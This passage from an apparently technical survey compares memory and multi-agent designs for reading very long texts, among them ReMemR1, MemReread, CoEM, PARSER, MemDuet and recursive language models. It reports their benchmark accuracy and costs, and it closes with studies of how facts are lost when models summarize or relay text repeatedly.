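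$$(m_t, s_t) = f(m_{t-1}, c_t, q, r_t), \qquad r_t = \arg\max_{m \in \{m_1, \dots, m_{t-1}\}} \frac{|\text{words of } s_{t-1} \text{ that occur in } m|}{|\text{words of } s_{t-1}|}.$$

Training rewards a correct final answer, as in MemAgent, but it also gives rewards at every chunk:

- The model earns a reward when the share of the correct answer's words in its memory rises, and a penalty when it falls.
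- It earns a reward when a search brings back words of the answer that are in neither the current memory nor the current chunk.
- It earns a reward for using the required format.

Since all 16 runs on a question read the same chunk at the same step, training can compare their rewards at that step. The reward for the final answer has a weight of 80%, and the other rewards have 20%. With a 3-billion-parameter model and 6,400 documents, this weighting gave 66.1% accuracy on HotpotQA. Rewarding only the final answer gave 63.3%, and reducing its weight to 20% gave 52.0%.

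These rewards count only words from the final answer. In the ticket question, a model would earn a reward for writing down "Ghent" but not for writing down the bandaged hand, although the destination is useless without that detail.

The table shows accuracy in percent. Each test has 128 questions, so a gap of five points is about six questions.

| Model and test | MemAgent, 50 documents | ReMemR1, 50 documents | MemAgent, 6,400 documents | ReMemR1, 6,400 documents |
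|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, HotpotQA | 81.8 | 82.3 | 75.8 | 80.8 |
| 7B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 61.7 | 63.9 | 44.7 | 50.3 |
| 3B, HotpotQA | 70.3 | 70.9 | 58.8 | 66.1 |
| 3B, 2WikiMultiHopQA | 41.4 | 53.5 | 25.9 | 37.8 |

ReMemR1 scored highest at every text length in the main results. Shi and colleagues also directly tested the recovery of details whose importance appears later. They put the evidence in reverse order, with more than half of the documents between one needed fact and the next. MemAgent's accuracy fell sharply on this test, and ReMemR1 scored much higher than MemAgent.

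The model has to learn what to search for. When the program used the original question as the query at every chunk, the 3B model often did worse than MemAgent, which has no search. ReMemR1 took 15% to 48% longer per question than MemAgent, and the search accounted for almost none of the extra time.

In the paper's main example, the question is which of two films, *Is There Justice?* or *The Barrier of Flames*, had the director who died first. Chunk 1 includes the director Stuart Paton's year of death, 1944, but the fact that he directed *Is There Justice?* appears only in chunk 3. MemAgent had not recorded the date, and it guessed wrongly after reading about an unrelated director. ReMemR1 recorded Paton's dates at chunk 1 and answered correctly.

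The example is weak evidence that searching helps, though. Paton's dates stayed in ReMemR1's current memory from the first chunk to the last, so the model did not need to search for them. It succeeded because it wrote them down before their importance was clear. Some of ReMemR1's advantage may therefore come from training that improved what the model records.

Shi and colleagues describe two failures in which the model repeatedly searched for "who's the president of the United States?", an example query from its instructions.

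### What an archive of memories cannot return

Ji and colleagues object that searching old memories helps only with facts that were once in a memory. *What Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) states more generally that a system cannot retrieve more than it has retained. The objection applies to the search but not to training that makes a model record more in the first place.

To test for this failure, Ji and colleagues built a set of questions called Global Reasoning. They made texts of up to a million tokens by scattering invented facts through essays by the programmer Paul Graham. One question is how many "magic anomalies" a facility in City_A registered. Early sentences report that a facility in Sector-X registered a "Category-B logical paradox", which seems unrelated to the question. A single sentence, between 50% and 90% of the way through, explains that Sector-X is in City_A and that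 such a paradox is the official name for a magic anomaly. Similar reports from a facility elsewhere serve as distractors. The other type of question is about the latest value of a setting that mostly appears under an alias.

With a 4B model, MemAgent did better than the underlying model and ReMemR1 did worse. Ji and colleagues had each system answer from its memory after every chunk. MemAgent's accuracy rose fairly steadily as it read, while ReMemR1's fluctuated and stalled or fell after the sentence that explained the aliases. ReMemR1 searched far more often than there were facts to find. In one text with ten events to count, its searches returned only fragments of the list and it counted one event, while MemAgent counted all ten.

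Ji and colleagues attribute the swings to the retrieved memories. Their 7B test supports this because both methods used the same weights, the ones released for ReMemR1. But the results do not show that searching during reading is generally harmful, since their own 4B version of ReMemR1 averaged 52.4% on the padded HotpotQA questions, compared with 47.5% for MemAgent.

MemAgent's success also complicates the argument about late relevance. In one million-token example, it recorded the apparently irrelevant events early, kept them until the alias appeared and counted them correctly. However, a report from Sector-X stands out in an essay about startups, so a model can easily guess that it might matter. That is harder to guess about a stranger in a queue at a station, who stands out less.

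### Rereading with a sub-question

MemReread, the system that Ji and colleagues propose, does not search while it reads. It goes through the text once, as MemAgent does, and looks for gaps afterwards:

1. The model reads all the chunks with the original question and produces a main memory.
2. It checks whether this memory is enough to answer the question. If not, it writes one sub-question about the most important gap.
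3. It rereads the whole text with the sub-question, starting from an empty memory, and answers the sub-question.
4. It merges that answer into the main memory, discards the temporary memory and returns to step 2.

The system can reread the text up to three times before it answers. For the ticket question, the main memory after one pass might include the fact that Ruth Amsel is the passenger with the bandaged hand. The sub-question would then be where that passenger was going. Chunk 1 states the answer, which looked irrelevant on the first pass, but on the second pass the model is looking for it.

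One question from 2WikiMultiHopQA asks when the mother of Princess Alexandra of Saxe-Coburg and Gotha died. MemReread reread the text once to identify the mother (Grand Duchess Maria Alexandrovna of Russia) and again to find when she died (24 October 1920). MemAgent answered 1910, a date that belonged to someone else, and ReMemR1 gave the date of Queen Victoria's death. Later chunks named the mother and gave the correct date together, but MemAgent kept the wrong date after reading them. Late relevance was therefore not the main problem, which shows that rereading can correct other kinds of mistake too.

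During training, a correct answer scores higher if the model reread fewer times. If every run on a question fails, the runs with more rereadings score higher, which encourages the model to keep looking.

The table gives accuracy in percent on 2WikiMultiHopQA with 4B models. The averages cover eight text lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens, and the last column gives seconds per question at a million tokens.

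| System | 8K | 32K | 128K | 512K | 1M | Average | Time at 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemAgent | 68.0 | 43.8 | 39.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 44 |
| ReMemR1 | 64.1 | 44.5 | 41.4 | 37.5 | 41.4 | 46.3 | 52 |
| MemReread | 70.3 | 59.4 | 54.7 | 46.9 | 45.3 | 58.4 | 158 |
| MemReread-Flash | 69.5 | 58.6 | 44.5 | 42.2 | 42.2 | 53.1 | 59 |

MemReread's average was also slightly higher than the 56.8% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which read each text in one call. MemReread's lead over MemAgent was largest at 64,000 tokens (25 points) and only 5.5 points at a million. One likely reason for the smaller lead is that every rereading goes through the same 200 or so rewrites as the first pass, so the model can lose the answer to a sub-question in the same way.

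The 12-point lead over ReMemR1 may not hold for other models. Ji and colleagues had to train the 4B version of ReMemR1 themselves. When they used the developers' released 7B version, ReMemR1 averaged 70.2% and MemReread 72.9%. On HotpotQA with 4B models, the averages were 52.4% and 53.0%, respectively.

Rereading helps even without sub-questions. When Ji and colleagues switched off rereading in the trained 4B model, its average score fell from 58.4% to 47.1%. When the model instead read four copies of the text in a row with only the original question, it averaged 54.4%. So about two thirds of the gain came from rereading and the rest from the sub-questions. Rereading alone can recover details whose importance appears later, because the model can use its memory from one pass to decide what to look for on the next. It also gives the model another chance to catch facts it missed for other reasons.

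The method works without special training. On texts of up to 128,000 tokens, using it with a single rereading raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 56.9% with MemAgent's procedure to 66.3%, and GPT-4.1 mini's from 70.4% to 75.0%.

### The cost of extra passes

A full rereading takes about as many model calls as the first reading, so three rereadings of a million-token text raise the total from about 200 calls to about 800. In practice, MemReread took three to four times as long as MemAgent.

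MemReread-Flash saves time by rereading only the eighth of the chunks whose words best match the sub-question. On long texts, it took about 1.4 times as long as MemAgent and kept more than half of the accuracy gain. On 8,000-token texts, which have only about two chunks, it took 2.8 times as long. Word matching can also miss a chunk that describes the clue in other words.

Ji and colleagues report that the model learned to adjust the number of rereadings to the task. It averaged 0.17 rereadings on RULER-QA, where the questions can mostly be answered in reading order, and between 2.8 and 2.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA at every length. But it used nearly all three permitted rereadings on 2WikiMultiHopQA, so it hardly distinguished between easy and hard questions within that set.

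InfMem, which retrieves chunks of the original text during its first pass, scored lower than MemReread at 16,000 tokens (62.5% to 71.1%) but higher at every length from 128,000 tokens up, leading by 12.5 points at 256,000. However, InfMem sometimes needs more than 40,000 tokens of context at once, while MemReread stays below 8,000.

### When the memory does not reveal the gap

MemReread can recover a fact only if the model detects from its final memory that something is missing. If that memory contains a plausible wrong answer, nothing in it signals a need to look again. In the story about the Bad Bloods, a memory that records the first plan and omits the twist would seem complete.

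The RULER-QA results suggest that this happens often. The model answered 36% of those questions wrongly but averaged 0.17 rereadings per question, so it reread for at most 17% of the questions. At least half of the wrong answers therefore came without rereading, though some of these errors may have had other causes, such as poor reasoning from a complete memory.

The sub-question also has to contain the right clue. If the first pass loses the link between Amsel and the bandaged hand, the model may ask where Ruth Amsel was going and miss chunk 1 again. The model would then need one rereading to learn who Amsel was and another to find the ticket.

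Rereading can damage a correct memory. For a question about the paternal grandmother of John, Duke of Durazzo, the first memory already contained the family links that led to the answer, Beatrice of Provence. The model still reread the text, with a question about John's mother, Maria of Hungary, and gave her name as the final answer.

In another case, the model mistook another person's date of death for the composer Burton Lane's. The right date turned up in a later rereading, but the model kept the wrong date because it had marked that one as confirmed. Ji and colleagues attribute about 90% of the failures they sampled to misreading a chunk and 10% to merging answers badly.

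### Keeping undecided passages

CoEM, a system from Li, Wu and colleagues, tries to avoid a second pass by postponing the decision about what matters. It divides a 1,024-token memory into 768 tokens for established facts and 256 for passages copied word for word. At each new chunk, the model can turn a copied passage into a short fact, keep it for later or drop it. A small separate model checks that the passage supports the fact. If the space for copied passages fills up, the program makes the model decide on the oldest ones first.

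Li, Wu and colleagues measured the effect of delay by reordering the passages for 128 HotpotQA questions with 6,400 documents each. When 128 chunks separated an early fact from the later one that showed its importance, CoEM had an F1 score of 74.5, while the best of the other memory systems, which included MemAgent and ReMemR1, scored 49.2. This is better evidence that late relevance hurts performance than a comparison between datasets, because only the order of the passages changed.

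CoEM still has to predict which passages might matter, and it can hold only a few of them in 256 tokens. In ordinary padded texts, lack of space forced it to drop 0.5% of the passages it had set aside, compared with 7.6% in texts with many possible sources. The share would probably be higher still in a novel, where almost any detail could matter later. Li, Wu and colleagues did not compare CoEM with MemReread.

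### Why two studies blame different losses

Ji and colleagues emphasize details that never enter the memory. Li and colleagues, who introduced separate memory blocks in July 2026, instead blame overwriting, because they found that capture stayed stable on longer texts while retention collapsed. Each group's test favors its own explanation. Ji and colleagues' test, Global Reasoning, deliberately puts the explanatory fact late, so early details look irrelevant. Li and colleagues used models without memory training, which are prone to overwriting, and checked only for the final answer, not for the facts that lead to it.

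The two findings are compatible. In a shuffled text with many chunks, the chance that two facts come in the wrong order depends little on the text's length. Late relevance should then cause a fairly constant loss, while overwriting causes a loss that grows with every chunk. With four memory blocks, the share of answers that never entered the memory stayed between 28% and 32% at all lengths from 112,000 to 896,000 tokens. Late relevance could explain much of that steady loss, but this is unconfirmed because the study did not record the order of the facts.

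## Parallel readers that exchange questions and findings

MemReread can search the whole text for the answer to a new question, but one model must then reread the chunks in order. If each chunk has its own reader, all the readers can work on the new question at once. A lead agent is a manager that can also ask questions. It collects the readers' replies and uses them to write the next question.

Let $q_k$ be the question in round $k$ and $r_{k,i}$ the reply from the reader of chunk $c_i$. Then

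$$r_{k,i} = g(c_i, q_k), \qquad q_{k+1} = h(q, q_1, r_1, \dots, q_k, r_k),$$

where $q$ is the original question, $r_k$ stands for all the replies in round $k$, and $g$ and $h$ are model calls by a reader and the lead agent. The only state that reaches a reader is the wording of $q_k$. A fact from chunk 2 can reach the reader of chunk 150 inside a question, after one round. In a chain it would first have to survive 147 rewrites.

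### LongAgent and conflicting answers

Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2024) built *LongAgent*, an early system of this kind, from Llama 2 7B, which has a context window of 4,000 tokens. After each round, a leader model either asks the readers a new question, settles a conflict between them or gives the final answer.

Most errors came from readers that made up answers. Readers usually found the answer when their chunk contained it, but often invented one when it didn't. Training on more unanswerable examples raised the share of correct refusals from 51.0% to 78.6%, but lowered accuracy on answerable examples from 83.3% to 78.3%. Even at the higher refusal rate, about 11 of 50 readers with irrelevant chunks would invent an answer.

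LongAgent settles conflicts by letting readers share their text:

1. It ignores readers that found nothing and groups the others by answer.
2. It picks one reader from each of two groups and joins their chunks.
3. A reader answers again from the joined text. The group that this new answer contradicts drops out, and the process repeats until one group is left.

In one test, the question was where a scholar named Sander had published an article on racial preferences in law schools. Twenty-two readers answered the *Wall Street Journal* and one gave the correct answer, the *Yale Law Journal*, so a majority vote would have picked the wrong journal. When a reader received the chunks behind both answers, it chose the *Yale Law Journal*.

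This exchange raised accuracy by 18.9% on average for texts of 1,000 to 128,000 tokens. The readers share original text, so the exchange itself drops no details, but it starts only when their answers differ. If a fact is split between two chunks, the two readers' answers don't conflict, so LongAgent doesn't join the chunks.

LongAgent scored 81.5% on questions about one document, compared with 62.0% for GPT-4. On questions that needed two documents, LongAgent scored 55.3% and GPT-4 scored 50.4%. Zhao and colleagues attribute the smaller gap mainly to LongAgent's leader, which was too weak to break up some questions correctly.

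### PARSER and the street question

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PARSER*, train only the lead agent, which receives the question but never the text. Each chunk of up to 4,096 tokens has a fixed reader, an ordinary Qwen3.5 4B model. If the chunk explicitly answers the lead agent's question, the reader returns a short answer and an exact quotation. Otherwise it returns "Unknown", and the program discards the reply.

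The street question from the left-luggage story, about where the person who took over the keys lives, takes two rounds.

| Round | Question to all four readers | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who took over the keys to the left-luggage office? | Reader 2: Ines Vidal. Others: Unknown. |
| 2 | Where does Ines Vidal live? | Reader 3: above the bakery on Mill Street. Others: Unknown. |

Swapping chunks 2 and 3, which would cause trouble for a chain, would change nothing here.

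The lead agent can also ask several questions in one round. In one test, it had to decide which film's director died first, *Everything's Ducky* or *Karthika*. The dates of death were in paragraphs 483 and 3,911 of a 6,400-paragraph text, but only paragraphs 5,527 and 5,631 linked the directors' names to the films. MemAgent recorded neither date because it read them before it reached those links. PARSER's lead agent asked for both directors in the first round and both dates in the second, and correctly chose *Everything's Ducky*.

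Training used HotpotQA questions padded to about 28,000 tokens and rewarded only a correct final answer. The table gives accuracy in percent for systems built on Qwen3.5 4B, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro for comparison. The averages cover eight text lengths from 7,000 to 896,000 tokens.

| System | HotpotQA, average | HotpotQA, 896K | 2WikiMultiHopQA, average | 2WikiMultiHopQA, 896K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
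| MemAgent, untrained | 45.1 | 19.8 | 54.5 | 34.9 |
| MemAgent | 78.6 | 72.9 | 60.6 | 45.1 |
| ReMemR1 | 78.9 | 73.4 | 77.4 | 60.7 |
| PARSER, untrained | 74.4 | 72.9 | 82.9 | 79.7 |
| PARSER | 84.6 | 85.4 | 87.0 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one call | 80.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 80.5 |

PARSER lost little accuracy as the texts grew longer. Much of the benefit comes from its design, since even with an untrained lead agent it did as well as a trained MemAgent on HotpotQA at 896,000 tokens.

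DeepSeek-V4-Pro did far better in Li, Qiu and colleagues' tests than in Ji and colleagues' tests, where it scored only 25.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA at a million tokens. Li, Qiu and colleagues set it to its highest reasoning level and asked for the final answer in a separate step. They also scored generously, accepting an answer if it contained the correct one or was contained in it. Ji and colleagues' finding that a 4B memory model overtook DeepSeek at that length may therefore not hold under other test conditions.

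Another experiment separates the effect of asking questions from that of splitting the text. On HotpotQA, Qwen3.5 4B averaged 64.4% when it read the whole text and answered without extended reasoning. When the trained lead agent questioned a single reader that had the whole text, the average rose to 73.8%. Splitting the text among several readers, with one chunk each, raised it to 84.6%. Using larger 9B readers barely changed the average (84.8%), but 2B readers lowered it to 78.3%.

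### Where the evidence lies

Li, Qiu and colleagues also moved the evidence around while keeping the questions the same, with 512 questions in each test. In texts of about 894,000 tokens, MemAgent did worst when the evidence lay between 50% and 70% of the way through. They suggest that the memory is already crowded by then and will still be rewritten many times. Reversing the logical order of the facts sharply lowered the scores of both MemAgent and ReMemR1. Putting more filler between two facts in their logical order also lowered both systems' scores. PARSER's accuracy stayed almost constant in all three tests.

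Distance had a different effect in MemAgent's original test, where a 14B model did slightly better when the two facts were at opposite ends of the text. The two tests used different models and questions, so a long gap between facts may reduce accuracy only for some models or questions.

### The cost of several rounds

At 896,000 tokens, PARSER took 78 seconds and MemAgent took 876 seconds when they ran one question at a time. With 32 questions running at once, PARSER took 59 seconds per question and MemAgent took 75. PARSER also had a second, smaller processor for its lead agent.

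On texts of 896,000 tokens, MemAgent wrote about 187,000 tokens per question, while PARSER's lead agent and readers together wrote about 1,300. But PARSER goes through the entire text in every round. If the server keeps the processed chunks in memory, each later round has to process only the new question. If the server runs out of memory, it must process the chunks again, and four rounds then require four times as much reading as MemAgent. This is why PARSER's speed advantage shrinks on a busy server.

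### Conflicts without shared text

PARSER's readers never combine their chunks, so the lead agent has to settle conflicts between their answers by asking more questions. When it asked who flew the aircraft *L'Oiseau Blanc*, one reader named François Coli, two named Charles Nungesser and Coli, and one named a painter whose work has a similar title. The lead agent then asked about Nungesser and Coli separately and correctly identified Nungesser as the "ace pilot and adventurer" in the question.

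It failed on a question about the husband of Princess Elene of Georgia. One reader had a passage about Elena Vladimirovna, a Russian grand duchess, and returned her husband's name. Another returned a passage containing the right answer, Prince Archil of Imereti, but the passage called the princess "Helene", so only someone who knew that this was Elene could recognize the answer. The lead agent chose the first reader's short, direct answer.

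The reader lacked the information to identify which Elena the question referred to, and the lead agent did not have the passage around the reader's answer. LongAgent's method of joining the two chunks might have revealed the mistake.

### Scanning ahead but updating in order

Song, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *MemDuet*, combine parallel reading with a sequential memory. A small model scans four consecutive chunks at once, using the same question and memory for each, and marks those that seem to call for an update. A larger model checks the marked chunks. It accepts each one with probability

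$$\alpha = \min\left(1, \frac{P_{\text{large}}(\text{update})}{P_{\text{small}}(\text{update})}\right).$$

If the small model gives an update a probability of 0.8 and the large model gives it 0.4, the chunk has a 50% chance of acceptance. The large model uses the first accepted chunk in document order to rewrite the memory. The program then discards the decisions about later chunks, and the small model scans those chunks again with the new memory.

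For the street question, the first chunk sets up the memory and the small model scans chunks 2, 3 and 4 together. If the large model accepts chunk 2 and records that Ines Vidal has the keys, the small model then looks at chunk 3 again, and the address now clearly matters. But if the address came before the keys, the small model would probably skip it, and MemDuet does not go back to it.

The table compares MemDuet with MemAgent, using a 7B model for the memory in both.

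| Test | MemAgent | MemDuet | Speed relative to MemAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 7K | 81.3% | 87.5% | 0.98 |
| HotpotQA, 896K | 74.2% | 82.0% | 18.7 |
| HotpotQA, 3.5M | 71.9% | 75.8% | 49.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 56K | 67.2% | 61.7% | 3.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA, 896K | 57.0% | 59.4% | 7.4 |

The lead at 3.5 million tokens is five questions out of 128, so the gain in speed is much clearer than the gain in accuracy. MemDuet is fast mainly because the large model never has to process most of the chunks. Almost none of the speed comes from working in parallel. Averaged over three lengths, MemDuet was 11.8 times as fast as MemAgent when the small model scanned one chunk at a time, and 12.2 times as fast when it scanned four at once. Scanning 16 or 32 chunks together was slower than scanning one, because each update threw away more work.

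The method also worked with commercial models without extra training. With models from the GPT-5.6 family, it cut the time per question from 439 to 128 seconds and the cost from $0.60 to $0.24. Accuracy fell from 61.6% to 61.0%.

### Handing subtasks to fresh copies

The agent in *Trained Agentic Context Management* decides for itself how to divide the reading. It can read a slice of the text or start a fresh copy of itself with a written subtask. Every copy has the same two tools and a window of 8,000 tokens. The model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, learned two main strategies from examples:

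- If the order of the text does not matter, the agent gives half of its range to each of two copies. They divide their halves in the same way until each slice is short enough to read, and the results combine on the way back up.
- If the order matters, the agent reads one slice, updates a running result and gives a fresh copy both the result and the rest of the text. This is a chain.

The agent has to request results that it can combine across its copies. One training question is how many sections have more sentences with a proper noun than without. A section can continue from one slice into the next, so a copy cannot return only the number of sections that qualify. It has to return both sentence counts for each section in its slice, and the top-level agent has to plan for this before any copy starts reading.

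An item that crosses a boundary belongs to the copy whose range contains its start. That copy reads 200 more tokens at a time until the item ends. Unlike simple overlap, this rule avoids counting an item twice.

The trained agent did about as well as GPT-5.4 on some long counting tasks. On OOLONG-synth, where a model classifies many short items and answers questions about the totals, the agent scored 56.1% at 80,000 tokens, and GPT-5.4 scored 53.9% in one call. At 160,000 tokens the agent scored 46.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 55.6%, and at 320,000 the two scored almost the same. Each length had only 30 questions.

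On RULER, the agent found every hidden needle at all lengths up to 320,000 tokens. Its score for listing the most common words fell from 100% at 10,000 tokens to 18% at 320,000. The copies reported incomplete information about word counts, and a word that is common overall may not stand out in any single slice. The agent's score for tracking variables fell from 100% to 64%.

Models without this training delegated badly. Some gave their copies the original question unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 started so many copies that a test of 100 questions used up $300, and it still counted too many items.

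### Recursive language models

A lead agent with hundreds of readers can have too many replies to read. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the lead agent keep the replies outside its context window. Their program stores the text as a variable in a Python session and gives the lead agent only basic information about the text, such as its length and first few words. The lead agent writes code that can search the text, call a model on each slice and save the replies in other variables. The agent sees only a shortened version of anything the code prints.

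For the train count, the code could add up the readers' subtotals and show the lead agent only the total. For the street question, the code could find Ines Vidal's name in one round of calls and insert it into the questions for the next.

This helps most when an answer depends on nearly everything in the text. OOLONG-Pairs has 20 questions about pairs of items in texts of 32,000 tokens. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 0.1 in one call, 43.9 when it could use code but not readers, and 58.0 when its code could call GPT-5 mini readers. The score rose to 76.0 when readers could start readers of their own, with up to three levels of calls.

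Adding a second level of calls lowered the OOLONG score of Qwen3-Coder, which made more coding errors, from 48.0 to 26.0. Readers made less difference when the task was to find facts in a thousand documents. GPT-5 scored 88.0% with code alone and 91.3% with readers, while an ordinary coding agent that had the documents in a file scored 94.0%.

The design allows parallel reading, but the tested version made its calls one after another. A typical run cost less than a single GPT-5 call, but a few runs where an answer was hard to find raised the average cost above that of a GPT-5 call.

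The latest results come from Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. They trained Qwen3.8-27B, mainly as the lead agent, and named the result RLM-27B. The table gives averages over eight sets of long-text tasks.

| System | Score | Turns by the lead agent | Tasks with any reader calls | Tokens read by the lead agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
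| Qwen3.8-27B, one call | 30.5 | 1 | none | not reported |
| Qwen3.8-27B, recursive | 46.1 | 18.4 | 43% | 263,000 |
| RLM-27B, recursive | 58.5 | 6.5 | 97% | 44,000 |

One of the eight collections has about 456 million tokens, so a single call could not handle it and scored zero. Without that collection, the three averages are 34.8, 43.4 and 57.6. Training therefore raised the average more than the recursive design alone did.

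The training was closely tailored to the tests. Claude Opus 5.5 studied separate examples from each collection, worked out a program to solve them, and created artificial tasks that required the same program. When Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained the model on shorter tasks that did not share the tests' structure, the average rose only from 46.1 to 48.5. Without training, Qwen3-30B-A3B, an older and weaker model, did worse as a recursive model (15.3) than in one call (22.6).

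The lead agent can also lose track of its task as its own history grows. In one experiment, it had to solve four tasks in a row, and each correct answer unlocked the next. RLM-27B solved all four in 55.2% of attempts, usually with one lead agent doing everything. After it was trained to solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy, it succeeded in 77.5%. Without that training, a hint to do this lowered the rate from 55.2% to 47.2%.

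### Compared with a chain

These designs differ in how long they take, how much they read and what they tend to miss.

| Design | Steps that wait for one another | Reading | What the lead agent or last call receives | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | One per chunk | The text once | The last message | Clues that only a later chunk explains |
| PARSER | One per round | The text once per question | Every reply except "Unknown" | Details that no question asks for |
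| MemDuet | One per window or update | Up to four scans by the small model, few chunks by the large one | One memory | Clues that the small model skips |
| Copies that halve the text | One per level | The text about once | Two results | Links that the subtask does not mention |
| Recursive language model | Depends on the code | Depends on the code | Shortened printouts | Anything that the code filters out |

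On a two-hop question about a text of 200 chunks, a chain makes 200 reader calls in sequence, while PARSER makes 400 calls in two parallel rounds. The extra calls let PARSER connect the facts regardless of the order in which they appear in the text.

A chain is better suited to a long series of changes that the text gives in order. Suppose the office keys change hands 50 times and the question is who has them at the end. A chain can keep the latest name and replace it at each handover. PARSER would need 50 rounds to follow the keys from person to person, but its limit is 12. It could ask for every handover at once, but the lead agent would have to put 50 replies in order.

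### Details that no one asks about

In the ticket question, the lead agent's first question might be where Ruth Amsel was travelling. Chunk 4 shows that Amsel is the passenger with the bandaged hand, but it does not give her destination. Under PARSER's rules, the reader of chunk 4 returns "Unknown", as do the other three readers, so the lead agent never receives the clue that would solve the problem.

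The lead agent can still recover by asking who Ruth Amsel is, and then where the passenger with the bandaged hand was going. Its prompt includes an instruction to rephrase or split a question before giving up, so it may well find the answer in three rounds.

A reply that looks complete is more dangerous. The lead agent might ask which gang the characters in the Bad Bloods story plan to raid. The reader of an early chunk returns "the Bad Bloods" with an accurate supporting quotation. If a later chunk reveals that the plan was a feint but does not name the real target, its reader returns "Unknown". The lead agent then has one well-supported answer and no sign of a conflict. A reader in a chain would at least have received the first plan before reaching the twist, although the chain in Guo and colleagues' test failed to revise it.

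PARSER's main tests hardly measure this weakness, because their questions break down into facts that the lead agent can ask for by name. Broader questions, such as what each chunk reveals about Ruth Amsel or the raid, would turn up more clues. But in a novel, almost every reader would reply to a broad question about a main character, and the lead agent would have to read all the replies.

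## What survives repeated passing

Most tests of these systems score only the final answer. A wrong answer can mean that the state lacked a fact or that the manager misread it, and a right answer can be a guess. Researchers can measure what survives more directly by planting known facts in a text, having models pass them on several times and counting how many remain in the messages. There are partial measures of this kind, namely the capture and retention rates of fixed-size memories, the coherence errors in book summaries and the accuracy of gists without lookup.

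A model that reads successive chunks receives new text before every rewrite, and this text competes with older facts for space. In a relay, each model receives only the previous message and rewrites it for the next, as in the game of telephone. Relays therefore show the effect of rewriting by itself, but not the effect of adding new text.

### Summaries that replace the text

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) tested repeated compression during chunk reading with Qwen2.5 1.5B. The model read a long document containing twelve scattered facts, each a label with a value, and had to answer questions about all of them after the last chunk. In one version, the model periodically replaced its working memory with a summary. In the other, the program archived every chunk and retrieved the relevant one for each question.

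With the archive, recall (the share of facts the model could give) stayed near 0.95 no matter how often the model compressed its memory. With summaries, recall ranged from 0.33 to 0.56, or about four to seven facts, and was lowest when the model compressed most often.

Colaco and Lahjouji predicted that errors would grow faster than linearly with the number of compressions, but the results do not clearly show this. Even the best setting lost 44% of the facts, and they describe the loss as roughly half at every frequency. They also treat the two versions as having the same average budget, but that budget excludes the archive, which stores the whole document.

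Their theory gives a minimum error rate for a state of $B$ bits. If $H(Y \mid Q)$ is the average number of bits in the answer $Y$ given the question $Q$, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of possible answers, then

$$P_{\text{error}} \ge \frac{H(Y \mid Q) - B - 1}{\log_2 |\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

Suppose the question asks for all twelve values at once and each value is one of a million equally likely numbers. The answer contains about 239 bits, and a model working from a 100-bit state must make at least one mistake 58% of the time. But a perfect code could fit 239 bits into 15 tokens, and ordinary text could probably hold the twelve labels and values in about a hundred, so the bound hardly explains the losses in the experiment. The model more likely used the space for other parts of the document.

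### Compressing a dense list of facts

Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, measured how recall changes as compression increases. They had models summarize lists of invented drug data, such as how strongly a compound binds to a target, and then asked for exact values. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column shows the expected score of a program that copied as many facts as would fit.

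| Compression | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Opus | GPT-5.4 | Simple copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 times | 25 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 50 |
| 5 times | 0 | 20 | 45 | 20 | 20 |
| 10 times | 0 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 10 |
| 20 times | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Only Claude Opus clearly did better than copying. GPT-5.4 got no answers right at twofold compression, and lack of space can't explain that, because half the list would have fitted unchanged. The models probably described the list in general terms, as people usually do in a summary. The scores are all multiples of 5, which suggests 20 questions per setting, so small differences mean little.

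Another result in the paper does not fit the table, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored zero at much milder compression. Claude compressed a list of 2,000 facts from 111,000 characters to about 3,000 characters, then answered 8 of 20 questions (40%) correctly and declined the other 12. If the summary had kept 40% of the whole list, it would have held 800 facts in less than four characters each, which is too few for a name and a value such as "47.3". The 40% score is therefore a poor estimate of how much such a summary keeps.

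Zahn and Chana's test of project decisions is closer to chunk reading, because new material arrived between compressions. A conversation of 88 turns contained 20 decisions that differed from common defaults, such as allowing seven retries instead of three. The model summarized the conversation, more work followed, and then it summarized its summary. On average over five runs, it kept 91% of the decisions after one round, 62% after two and 46% after three. Total compression also rose over those rounds, from 9 to 17 to 31 times, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from repeated rewriting and how much from having less space.

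At about the same degree of compression, the model kept 91% of the decisions, while models kept at most 15% of the drug data. The compression ratio alone is a poor predictor of how much will be lost. Every line of the drug list contained a value that someone might ask for, but the conversation had only 20 such details among much other talk.

The losses also differed in how easy they were to notice. When asked for a missing drug value, the model's answer was that it did not have the information. When it had lost a project decision, it used the common default without flagging any uncertainty, so a manager that receives such a state has no reason to go back to the source.

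### A news article passed on a hundred times

In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested a relay with an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. Gemini 3 Flash passed the article through 100 calls, with an instruction to share "the important parts" with the next agent. The researchers repeated the relay 100 times and checked each message for 26 details.

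On average, 8.8 details (34%) remained at the end, in a message of about 50 words. Most of the losses came in the first 20 steps, after which the number stayed near nine because the message had reached a form that the model could pass on almost unchanged. If the model had lost details at a constant rate, 81% would have remained after 20 steps. Chunk reading may never reach such a stable form, because every new chunk gives the model a reason to revise the message.

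The city's name, Riverside, survived in every chain. The project's cost, and quantities such as the number of new jobs, generally survived in more than half. Dates survived in 35% of cases, the council's 6–3 vote in 30%, and people's names in between a quarter and a half. Percentages, quotations, claims, hedges and the project's duration survived least often, with fewer than a quarter left at the end and half gone within one to three steps.

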